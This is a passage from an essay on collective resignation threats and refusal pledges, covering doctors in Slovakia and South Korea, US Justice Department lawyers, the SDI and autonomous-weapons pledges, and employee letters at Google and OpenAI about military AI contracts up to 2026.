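Slovak doctors copied the Czech campaign within months. They wanted their pay set at the same multiple of the average wage, more money for hospitals, and an end to a plan to turn public hospitals into joint-stock companies. In September 2011, 2,411 of them gave notice, as reported in Eurofound's *Doctors end strike alert in protracted hospital crisis* (2012). They were about a third of the country's hospital doctors, and their notices would take effect on 1 December. Their union leader personally delivered more than 600 of the resignation letters to Bratislava's University Hospital.

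A few days earlier, the government had declared a state of emergency in 15 hospitals, under which doctors who stopped work faced fines or prison (Associated Press, 2011). In Košice, 210 doctors withdrew their notices. Elsewhere, more than 1,200 notices took effect (Terenzani, 2011, *Doctors return to hospitals*), so about half of the doctors who had resigned in September held out. Many of them stayed at home on sick leave despite the emergency order. Their union had recommended that they get declared unfit for work because of tiredness and stress (Global Voices, 2012). The government borrowed 25 army doctors from the Czech Republic.

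The two sides settled two days later. The doctors got 1.25 to 2.3 times the average wage, a guarantee of their old jobs, and a halt to the hospital conversions. So a threat can succeed even if half the people who made it drop out, provided that those who follow through are the ones hospitals most need. *Slovakian doctors promise further action to secure affordable healthcare* puts the number who left at 1,600 and reports that they included seven in ten surgeons and anaesthetists. The union also told doctors not to accept contracts from hospital directors one at a time, which would have let the directors leave out those they considered troublemakers.

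Slovak doctors threatened to resign en masse again in 2022. More than 2,000, about a quarter of the total, gave notice for 1 December (Hornak, 2022, *More than 2,000 doctors in Slovakia are threatening to resign*). The government offered some of them raises of up to 46%, but the union held out for the rest of its eight demands. Ministers conceded the last of these on 26 November. Average pay would rise from €3,493 a month to €4,574, according to Prochazka (2022, *Doctors' strike over, MPs' turn now*).

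The next government cut the 9.7% annual rise promised in that agreement to 3%, then offered 6.4%, and in late 2024 the doctors resigned for a third time. "Things only start moving when resignations are on the table," their leader said in The Slovak Spectator's *Doctors begin resignation wave* (2024). Parliament let the government refuse their notices for up to 120 days and imprison those who would not work, according to Euronews' *Slovakia passes law that could ban doctors from quitting* (2024). Ministers still agreed within weeks to restore the original raises.

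The dispute over South Korea's trainee doctors lasted much longer. In February 2024 the government announced that it would raise annual medical school admissions by 2,000, from 3,058. The trainees, who do much of the routine and overnight work in large teaching hospitals, demanded that the government drop the increase entirely. Trainees at the biggest hospitals in Seoul gave four days' warning, then handed in individual resignations and walked out on 20 February. Eventually more than 90% of the country's roughly 13,000 trainees had left.

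The government told hospitals not to accept the resignations, which also kept the trainees from working as doctors elsewhere. It ordered them back to work and began proceedings to suspend their licences. Few returned. Senior doctors covered the wards, hospitals postponed operations, and nurses took on some of the trainees' tasks. By the summer the government had given up on punishing the trainees and let hospitals accept the resignations, and many trainees found jobs in ordinary clinics. About 1,500 extra students still started in 2025.

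The deadlock ended only after President Yoon Suk Yeol lost office. He declared martial law in December 2024, with a decree that ordered the trainees back to work within 48 hours. Parliament overturned martial law that night, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Thirteen days later the government returned the 2026 medical school intake to 3,058, mainly to bring back students who were boycotting classes. Most of the trainees went back to hospitals that September. The government later approved a smaller increase, starting in 2027. The reversal is hard to credit to the trainees alone, but it probably wouldn't have happened if they had stayed at work.

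### Lawyers whose departure would have been a signal

In March 2004 lawyers at the US Justice Department concluded that part of a secret warrantless surveillance programme had no legal basis. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the programme's renewal. The White House renewed it anyway. Comey and others wrote letters of resignation, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, was also prepared to resign. Comey told a Senate committee in 2007 that he had held back his letter because Ashcroft's chief of staff asked him to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. On 12 March President George W. Bush met Comey and then Mueller, and agreed to change the programme.

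Bush would have lost very little labour if Comey and Mueller had left, and he could have appointed a new deputy attorney general within the hour. But voters and members of Congress would have learned in an election year that his own appointees thought he was breaking the law. In his memoir, Bush recalled thinking of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy both left office because they would not dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, but the departures helped persuade Congress to start impeachment proceedings.

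In the second case, on 3 January 2021, President Trump was considering making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general. Clark wanted to send officials in Georgia a letter falsely stating that the Justice Department had found significant concerns about the presidential election there. Before a meeting with Trump that evening, the heads of the department's divisions had agreed on a call to resign if Clark took over. At the meeting, Richard Donoghue, the acting deputy attorney general, told Trump that he would lose the department's whole leadership within hours and perhaps hundreds of other lawyers within days. Steven Engel, who led the Office of Legal Counsel, added that nobody would pay attention to Clark's letter, because the public would see only that Trump had gone through attorneys general until he found one to sign it. Trump decided that evening to keep the existing acting attorney general.

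Engel's point explains why a threat from so few people was enough. The letter would have been useful to Trump only if others took it as the department's honest opinion, and the resignations would have made that hard to believe. The resignations would also have been convincing because Trump had appointed these lawyers himself. Under Lohmann's reasoning about protest crowds, people with no record of opposition reveal the most when they join.

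A threat to resign can't deter a superior who is willing to let the public see the resignation. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, offered to resign rather than ask a judge to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor. Justice Department leaders accepted her resignation, at least six more prosecutors left, and someone else signed the request.

### What made the difference

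| Case | Who threatened to leave | Warning | Legal countermeasure | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, 2007 | 12,800 health workers | Five weeks | Compulsory work for a week at a time | Deal the night before |
| Czech Republic, 2010–11 | 3,830 doctors, about 24% | Ten months | None | Deal 12 days before |
| Slovakia, 2011 | 2,411 doctors, about a third | Two months | State of emergency | About half left; deal after two days |
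| Slovakia, 2022 | Over 2,000 doctors, about a quarter | Two months | None used | Deal five days before |
| South Korea, 2024–25 | Over 90% of trainees | Four days | Orders to return, threats to licences | Reversal after 14 months |
| Justice Department, 2004 | A few top officials | About a day | None | Programme changed |
| Justice Department, 2021 | Nearly all the senior leadership | Hours | None | Appointment dropped |

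The share of staff who take part is a bad predictor of whether a resignation threat succeeds. A quarter of Czech doctors achieved more in two months than nine tenths of South Korean trainee doctors did in a year. It also matters whether others can do the work. An operation can't go ahead without an anaesthetist, but senior doctors can cover for trainees, although they get too little rest and the work is more expensive.

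The South Korean trainees also walked out before serious bargaining had begun. During a notice period, a government can still avoid the whole loss by giving way. Once the trainees had left, the South Korean government had already suffered much of the political damage, and each further week did less harm because hospitals were adapting. A long warning, which should help an employer prepare, didn't help the Czech government much, partly because surgeons take years to train and partly because the minister spent most of the time doubting the numbers.

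Clear demands seem to have helped mainly when the two sides could compromise. Ministers and doctors can agree on pay of 2.3 times the average wage, or spread a raise over four years. The South Korean trainees' demand was just as clear, but they wanted no increase in medical school admissions. The Justice Department's lawyers also left no room for compromise over Clark, but Trump could meet their demand simply by not appointing him.

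Public sympathy mattered less than one might expect. In a poll of about 1,000 Finns, 61% approved of the planned resignations, while most Slovaks in 2011 thought the doctors were acting in their own interest. Both groups of staff won most of what they wanted. In South Korea, where about three quarters of people told Gallup in February 2024 that the extra medical school places were mainly a good thing, the government could hold out longer without losing votes over it.

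Emergency powers may have frightened some people into staying, as in Košice, but no government ended a dispute by using them. It is difficult to force a doctor with a sick note to operate. Governments did have a real objection to the resignations. Finland's prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, argued that the nurses had used resignations to get around the agreed limits on strikes, which exist to keep harm to others within reason, according to Eurofound's *Controversy over law restricting right to strike in healthcare sector* (2008).

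### The threats nobody remembers

These cases probably make resignation threats look more effective than they are. A union that asks its members to resign and gets only 200 signatures has good reason not to publicize it. Smaller disputes are poorly documented even when people do give notice. In one, at a Slovak hospital in 2012, doctors resigned in support of 11 sacked colleagues, who kept their jobs but had to accept lower pay, The Slovak Spectator (2012) reported. *Devolution and its effects on health workforce and commodities management* reports that when Kenyan health workers went on strike in 2013, several county governments sacked all the strikers and advertised their posts. A threat to resign would have had little force against those counties, since they were willing to replace the strikers anyway.

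The cases also aren't independent, since people copy what has worked. Finnish nurses prepared mass resignations again in 2022 because the tactic had succeeded in 2007, and they won pay rises of at least 17.3% over five years (Jokinen, 2022, *Nurses' unions accept the new pay deal*). Private threats are even harder to count. The public learned of the 2004 threat three years later, and only because Comey testified. Others may have succeeded or failed without becoming public. The known cases can therefore show how a resignation threat works, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the next one is to succeed.

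### How far a frontier lab is like a hospital

The engineers who keep a frontier lab's large training runs going are roughly comparable to a hospital's anaesthetists. If they quit, a rival might overtake the lab while it looked for replacements. But stopping a training run doesn't immediately endanger lives, and the lab can keep selling its existing models, so it might hold out for months, as the South Korean hospitals did.

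The doctors also had less to lose than AI engineers would. Hospitals abroad paid better, and the Slovak agreement of 2011 let the doctors return to the same jobs. Few AI engineers could replace several million dollars of unvested shares. The doctors also stayed on the wards during their notice period because hospitals needed them. American employers can usually dismiss staff without notice, so a lab that received 60 resignations effective Friday could cut off the signers' access on Monday. It would lose their work four days early but would also stop them from recruiting others. Without a union like Tehy or LOZ, its Slovak counterpart, nobody could insist that the lab take everyone back.

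The demands differ too. A lab and its staff could bargain over the length of a delay or the number of outside tests, but hardly over whether to build a system that the staff thought might kill everyone.

A threat like the Justice Department lawyers' needs fewer people. If a lab's chief scientist, head of safety and top lawyer were all about to resign over one decision, customers and regulators would want to know why, and the company might prefer to reconsider. But the Justice Department lawyers could point to a law that they said the president was about to break. If safety staff resign over a risk that no law or published company rule covers, a chief executive can more easily describe them as colleagues who saw things differently.

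## Scientists' pledges to refuse work, from missile defence to autonomous weapons

The Justice Department's lawyers worked for one department and objected to something one president was about to do. Scientists who object to a whole line of research have a harder task, because they work for many employers and no single employer can end the research by giving in. Some have therefore publicly pledged to refuse the work, whoever offers it.

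### Refusing money for Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to develop a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". In 1984 its managers set up an office to fund university research. "People go where the bucks are," said the office's director, James Ionson, as Steve Nadis reported in *Science and the Military* (1988), a special issue of *Science for the People*, a magazine run by scientists who opposed military research.

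David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against taking Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) money in May 1985. By mid-June they were circulating a petition among the faculty, according to Physics Today. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", a promise that took effect immediately for each person, regardless of how many others signed.

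The signers argued that research at well-known universities would make the programme look respectable just when its managers wanted more support from Congress. On this view, even harmless research would help SDI. They had some reason to worry. *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1985) reports that the presidents of MIT and Caltech had already objected when the SDI office used their universities' names for a research consortium in which only a couple of their faculty took part.

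Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed the pledge by the end of September 1985. At Princeton, 42 of 56 physicists and 25 of 42 mathematicians had signed by October, according to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (The Press, 1985). In May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. Nadis later put the American total above 7,000, including 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 highest-rated physics departments.

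Scientists could refuse SDI money and still think the research should be done. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986), 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but respondents favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The survey covered physicists in industry as well as universities, so its results can't be compared directly with the counts from elite departments. Still, it suggests that many signers objected more to what a grant would signify than to the experiments it would pay for.

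### What the signers gave up

Professors who signed the pledge kept their salaries, students and laboratories, but gave up the chance to apply for SDI funding. How much that mattered depended on their field. A cosmologist whom SDI would never have funded gave up almost nothing, but physicists at Princeton expected the pledge to hurt some researchers because other funding was getting tight. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said that very little of the programme's work was basic research and that only a small share of engineers and technical staff had signed.

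Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had much more to lose by making the same promise. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories said that for many of them, refusing to work on SDI would amount to quitting. He and others therefore wrote a letter instead, asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research, and more than 2,100 current and former laboratory scientists signed it. The professors who signed the pledge mostly worked on other things, so they were less able to withhold labour from SDI than the laboratory scientists were.

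A few people did give up paid work on SDI. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day, because he had concluded that nobody could make the system trustworthy. Richard Ruquist, a physicist who had spent 27 years on defence research, left a contractor in 1987 after the government began talking about deploying a system within ten years. Both then campaigned against the programme. But they left separately, and neither had made a demand that SDI's managers could have met to keep him.

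### What the boycott changed

SDI's managers played down the boycott from the start. By August 1985 academics had sent them nearly 2,000 applications, and one official told The Christian Science Monitor that he wasn't worried about "two or three universities". When prominent physicists refused to take part, Ionson answered that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one." Donald Hicks told senators at his confirmation hearing as undersecretary of defense that he was not keen to fund people who spoke out against his department's aims, even for basic research. Critics who depended on other Pentagon grants had reason to take this as a warning.

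The spending figures support the managers. SDI funding for university research rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987, after adjusting for inflation, according to another article in Science for the People. The pledge could not stop other researchers from applying for the money, including some who had little interest in missiles. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles described a Cornell engineer who used it to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

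Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, was less dismissive than his staff. In 1985 he spoke of "only a few diehards" among its opponents. A year later he said that the campaign for signatures was "having a lot of impact", and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. He had plenty of applicants, so he was presumably worried about losing political support.

Kogut hoped the boycott would damage SDI politically. In *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* (1986), he told The Christian Science Monitor that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reassess it. Congress tried to cut about $2 billion from the $5.7 billion that Reagan requested for 1988. Congressional aides told Nadis that the boycott had helped, but they could not separate its influence from that of the laboratory letter and several critical studies. One of those studies, by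 the American Physical Society, found that at least a decade of research was needed just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work.

The programme outlived the boycott by several years. The Clinton administration scaled it back and renamed it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and nobody built the shield that Reagan had described. Technical obstacles and the end of the Cold War would probably have led to much the same result without the pledge. More plausibly, the signers helped make Congress sceptical sooner.

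In 1957, 18 leading West German scientists declared that they would take no part in making atomic weapons. But their government mainly wanted to equip its army to use American warheads, which the scientists could not prevent by refusing to work, and parliament approved this the next year. Nadis therefore gave them too much credit when he wrote that they had ended their government's bomb project.

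In *Discursive Choices* (2007), Rebecca Slayton, who studies the politics of technical expertise, argues that the boycotters chose language that let them challenge military research on campus while still fitting into existing institutions as ordinary physics professors. This probably helped them recruit colleagues who would never have joined a march. It also fits Wright's complaint that most signers went back to their research once the excitement had passed.

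Other scientists shared the doubts about SDI but disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina described himself as deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. A secret ballot avoids the pressure that a public list of names can put on a young physicist without tenure. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on the question, and 57% of them refused to lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy".

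### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a pledge against such weapons. Signers called on governments to pass laws against them and promised that, until such laws existed, they would "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using the weapons.

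More than 5,000 people eventually signed the pledge. They included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and the three co-founders of DeepMind, which also signed as an organisation (The Next Web, 2018). Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, also signed. Bengio thought the pledge could influence public opinion by shaming companies that developed the weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

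The SDI boycotters had promised not to do one identifiable thing, but the 2018 signers used the word "support", which nobody had defined. It was unclear, for example, whether an engineer who improved a general-purpose model would have supported an autonomous weapon if an army later used the model to choose targets. The pledge specified no event that would require a signer to act, and it had no penalty and nobody to judge whether a signer had broken it. In 2018 most signers could keep it without changing what they did.

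In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons work from its published AI principles. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. In January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

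### Asking signers to act

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the next two months trying to keep Google from agreeing to such terms. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) describes asking a series of well-known people for help and mostly failing to get it.

He decided against organising a mass resignation threat. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing Dean, now its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, would be a disaster. He also worried that the company could break up a group of senior staff by offering a few of them large bonuses to stay. He therefore looked for one person whose departure would cost Google more than the contract was worth. Such a threat doesn't require a minimum number of participants, but it depends entirely on that one person being willing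 to make it.

Dean went further in public than any other Google executive by signing a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Some Pentagon officials reportedly became warier of Google afterwards, remembering that it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. In March Turner met Dean for lunch and brought a 25-page draft of contract limits, which included a review body that Dean would head. Dean didn't take up the proposal. Turner also sent the draft to Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff. Turner says they never answered him.

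Fortune (2026) reported that Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a protest letter from nearly 600 employees. According to press reports, the contract included a statement that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Turner left on 9 June without another job, and knew of only one other person who had left because of the deal.

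Turner thinks the signers who stayed should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or quit. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have won Google at least some binding limits. He acknowledges that this is a guess, and it isn't a very secure one. Dean might have made a threat that Google's chief executive refused to believe, or the company might have decided to risk losing him. Turner left private conversations out of his account, so the public can't tell what Dean or Hassabis argued inside Google.

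In an interview after Google dropped its weapons ban, Hassabis defended the change, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He said the company's basic principle was that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh its risks, and insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this can't be reconciled with deleting an explicit ban. But someone who believes that democracies need good military AI could also believe that a general contract doesn't amount to supporting autonomous weapons, particularly when it contains a sentence discouraging them. The pledge left each signer to decide alone whether such a contract counted as support.

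Turner asked the academics for something different, which was public statements backing Anthropic. He approached Russell and Bengio in February at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association and told the audience that its members would probably vote on one. No vote took place and no statement followed. Turner calls this a broken promise, though in the remarks Turner recorded, Russell said that the association would try to hold the poll if it had time. One reason Turner later heard was that Anthropic had already made its position clear.

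Neither professor worked for Google, and the 2018 pledge did not oblige them to comment on its contracts, so their silence did not break it. Their silence does show how hard it is to get prominent people to oppose a government on short notice. Turner also approached only a handful of the 5,000 signers, most of whom have never had an employer with a contract like Google's. For the few who had, the pledge had become much harder to keep. In 2018 they weren't doing the kind of work it ruled out, but by 2026 keeping it might have meant giving up the most important job they would ever have.

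### Researchers who stopped their own work

Most biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Nearly all life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Biologists who wanted to understand life, or to make drugs that the body breaks down more slowly, began to consider building a bacterium with all of these molecules reversed.

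A mirror bacterium might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they could miss it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough to eat, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell but gave up the goal after examining these risks with specialists from other fields. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published an article in *Science* calling on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules, including possible drugs, to continue.

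It was a good time to stop because the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, so no company had a product to protect and few people had built a career on the project. Adamala's example was also more persuasive than a signature from someone in another field would have been, since she was giving up research she had wanted to do. But the moratorium is voluntary, and no well-funded laboratory close to success has tested it yet. Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Some would stop before anyone builds a mirror-image ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, while others think it is too useful for drug research to give up.

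### Stopping a project or denying it respect

| | SDI boycott | Autonomous weapons pledge | Mirror life moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to signers | Possible grants | Little in 2018; possibly a job later | A research goal, for the few pursuing it |
| How to detect a breach | Grant records, and colleagues who would notice | Difficult, because "support" is vague and military contracts are often secret | Grant applications and published results, unless the work is secret |
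| People willing to do the work instead | Close to 2,000 applicants within months | Other AI companies and weapons makers | Few laboratories with the skills, and cautious funders |
| Main purpose | To deny the programme scientific respectability | To shame developers and encourage a ban | To prevent anyone from creating the organism |

Hiring substitutes does much less to weaken a pledge that aims to deny a project respectability. The government could hire two lesser physicists for every famous one who refused, but with 57% signed up to the pledge, it could not tell Congress that the country's best physics departments were behind SDI. The Justice Department lawyers relied on the same kind of embarrassment in 2021.

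A pledge that aims to prevent something altogether needs almost everyone to keep it. If 50 laboratories could each build a mirror bacterium, and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping its promise not to, the chance that all 50 keep it is about 60%. The mirror life scientists therefore appealed to funders as well as to one another, since a laboratory that breaks its promise still needs money. AI researchers have no comparable group of funders, because frontier labs pay for research from sales and private investment. If the staff of one lab refused to build a dangerous system, they might delay it, but a rival could still build it.

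Embarrassment also has to reach people with power over the project. Congress controlled SDI's budget and could listen to physicists instead of the Pentagon. Google's customer in 2026 was the government, which wanted fewer restrictions, so a protest by Dean would have had to persuade Google's chief executive, its other customers or the public. It might have, because Dean was not a habitual critic.

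The SDI boycott was also easier to keep because it concerned the signers' own actions. A physicist knew whether she had applied for a grant, and could refuse one without her university changing anything. Dean and Hassabis's employer, by contrast, could put their promise in doubt by signing a contract. The 2018 pledge did not say what signers should do if that happened. For example, it did not commit them to resign if the company sold its models for military use without a binding requirement that a person approve each attack.

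## Employee letters and walkouts at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, Google decided to give up a military contract after thousands of its employees objected. They hadn't said what they would do if Google kept it. Staff at Google and other AI companies have since tried several times to change company decisions, usually with letters, and most of these attempts have achieved less.

### Project Maven

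Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and analyse objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war, but they made no joint threat to leave. Roughly 4,000 people signed, about 5% of the workforce at the time, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

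On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The staff had wanted an immediate end to the contract and a complete ban on military technology, so Google met much, but not all, of each demand.

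Greene reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is better evidence of cause than most such disputes provide. But the letter wasn't the only pressure on her. Nine engineers in her division had effectively held a small research strike earlier that year by refusing to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's system from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for secret government work, and managers postponed it.

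Giving up Maven also cost Google little. The Next Web values the contract at a few million dollars. Leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been only about 0.2% of the company's revenue. The Pentagon did not need Google either, since Palantir took over the work. Like the physicists who boycotted Star Wars, Google's employees could get their own institution to leave a project but could not end it.

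That November, about 20,000 Google employees, a fifth of the workforce, left their desks for part of a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. It was the company's largest walkout, though it was not about AI. Within a week Google stopped forcing harassment complaints into private arbitration, and early in 2019 it did the same for other disputes with staff. It did not grant the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board, which would have given staff some say over later decisions.

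### How Google dropped its promise

The AI principles restrained Google for a while. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with the principles. But in December 2022 it won a share of a similar contract worth $9 billion. In February 2025 it deleted the promises on weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

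Google had grown from about 85,000 employees to more than 180,000 by then, so at least half of its staff had joined since the Maven letter. Managers had written the principles and could delete them. Staff could enforce them only by campaigning again, with a different workforce and at a time when the military market was larger.

Protesting had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month almost 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking the lab to end its military contracts. Google did not do so, although the letter had support from about the same share of the lab as the Maven campaign had from the whole company.

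### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to drop its limits on military use, Google and OpenAI staff published a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". In the letter, quoted by The Decoder, they hoped that their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

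The signers accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to Writtenly Hub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The companies face the same problem as the residents in Tabarrok's example of the unbuilt dike. A lab that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival and may also be punished, but if all the labs refuse, the Pentagon has few good alternatives. The employees could not make an agreement between companies, so they could only ask their executives to make one.

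Lee (2026) reported that the organisers checked that signers worked at Google or OpenAI and let them stay anonymous. The number of signers grew from just over 220 on 27 February to nearly 900 by 10 March, when Fortune (2026) covered a related court filing. About 800 worked at Google, or 0.4% of its workforce, and about 100 worked at OpenAI, or around 2%.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon while people were still signing the letter, a few hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. It announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two look like what the signers had asked for, but Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, complained publicly that the company had accepted use of its AI for "any lawful purpose" and covered it with "window dressing". Altman admitted that the deal had been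 rushed, but said he was surprised that critics trusted unelected technology executives more than government officials to decide how the military should use AI.

The letter's signers had "hoped" for a refusal but had not said what they would do if they didn't get one. OpenAI's managers could therefore sign the agreement and wait to see whether anyone left.

### The letter that arrived on signing day

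Google was negotiating too. On 27 April more than 600 of its employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. They mainly argued that because classified networks are cut off from the internet, Google would be unable to see what anyone asked its models to do, and so could not detect a breach of any limits it had negotiated.

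Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, defended the contract on Tuesday (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026).

The talks had been under way since at least March and may simply have finished that afternoon, so the timing does not show that Google hurried to act before staff could make a threat, as Schelling would have advised. Either way, the letter came too late to influence much. Staff had been raising these objections since February, when more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean asking for the same red lines as Anthropic's, so Pichai had two months to decide that he could accept their disapproval.

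A third of the signers withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Anonymity probably increased the number of signers, but it also made those signatures less binding. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who signed by name, said management had responded to employees' worries mainly by encouraging them to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts.

Meeting the demand would also have cost Google far more than meeting the one in 2018. The Pentagon had asked for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in its next budget, and it had just punished a supplier that refused its terms. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to contracts like Google's. If Pichai had turned down the contract, Google would have lost the business and risked being blacklisted, and the Pentagon would still have had at least two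 other frontier models.

According to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026), a few people left afterwards, including Alex Turner and a Google director who thought the company's management had "lost its moral compass". Others at Google DeepMind tried to unionize.

### A quieter campaign at OpenAI

While Google employees were publicly losing their dispute, OpenAI employees were making progress on a smaller one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes strict AI regulation. In May 2026 employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's links to the fund. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund, which pleased the employees, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently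 candid about Leading the Future*.

Seven current OpenAI employees also gave more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). By the start of October, Brockman had abandoned plans to give another $25 million, International Business Times reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), which draws on internal staff messages, credits the staff with his reversal.

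The researchers were in a strong position because companies had recently offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the most sought-after people. But Brockman could also concede without delaying a model or losing a customer. The June concession may also have been smaller than it looked. Transformer found that one of the fund's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", which contradicts the company's account.

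### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest cross-company letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, and none of them promised to leave or stop work if the government did nothing.

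akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), saved that evening, has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 are anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, Willison noted. Two years earlier, when staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about AI risks, they had found 13 current and former employees willing to sign.

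The new letter was much easier to sign because management agreed with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Not every executive approved. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg complained on the day his chief scientist signed that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

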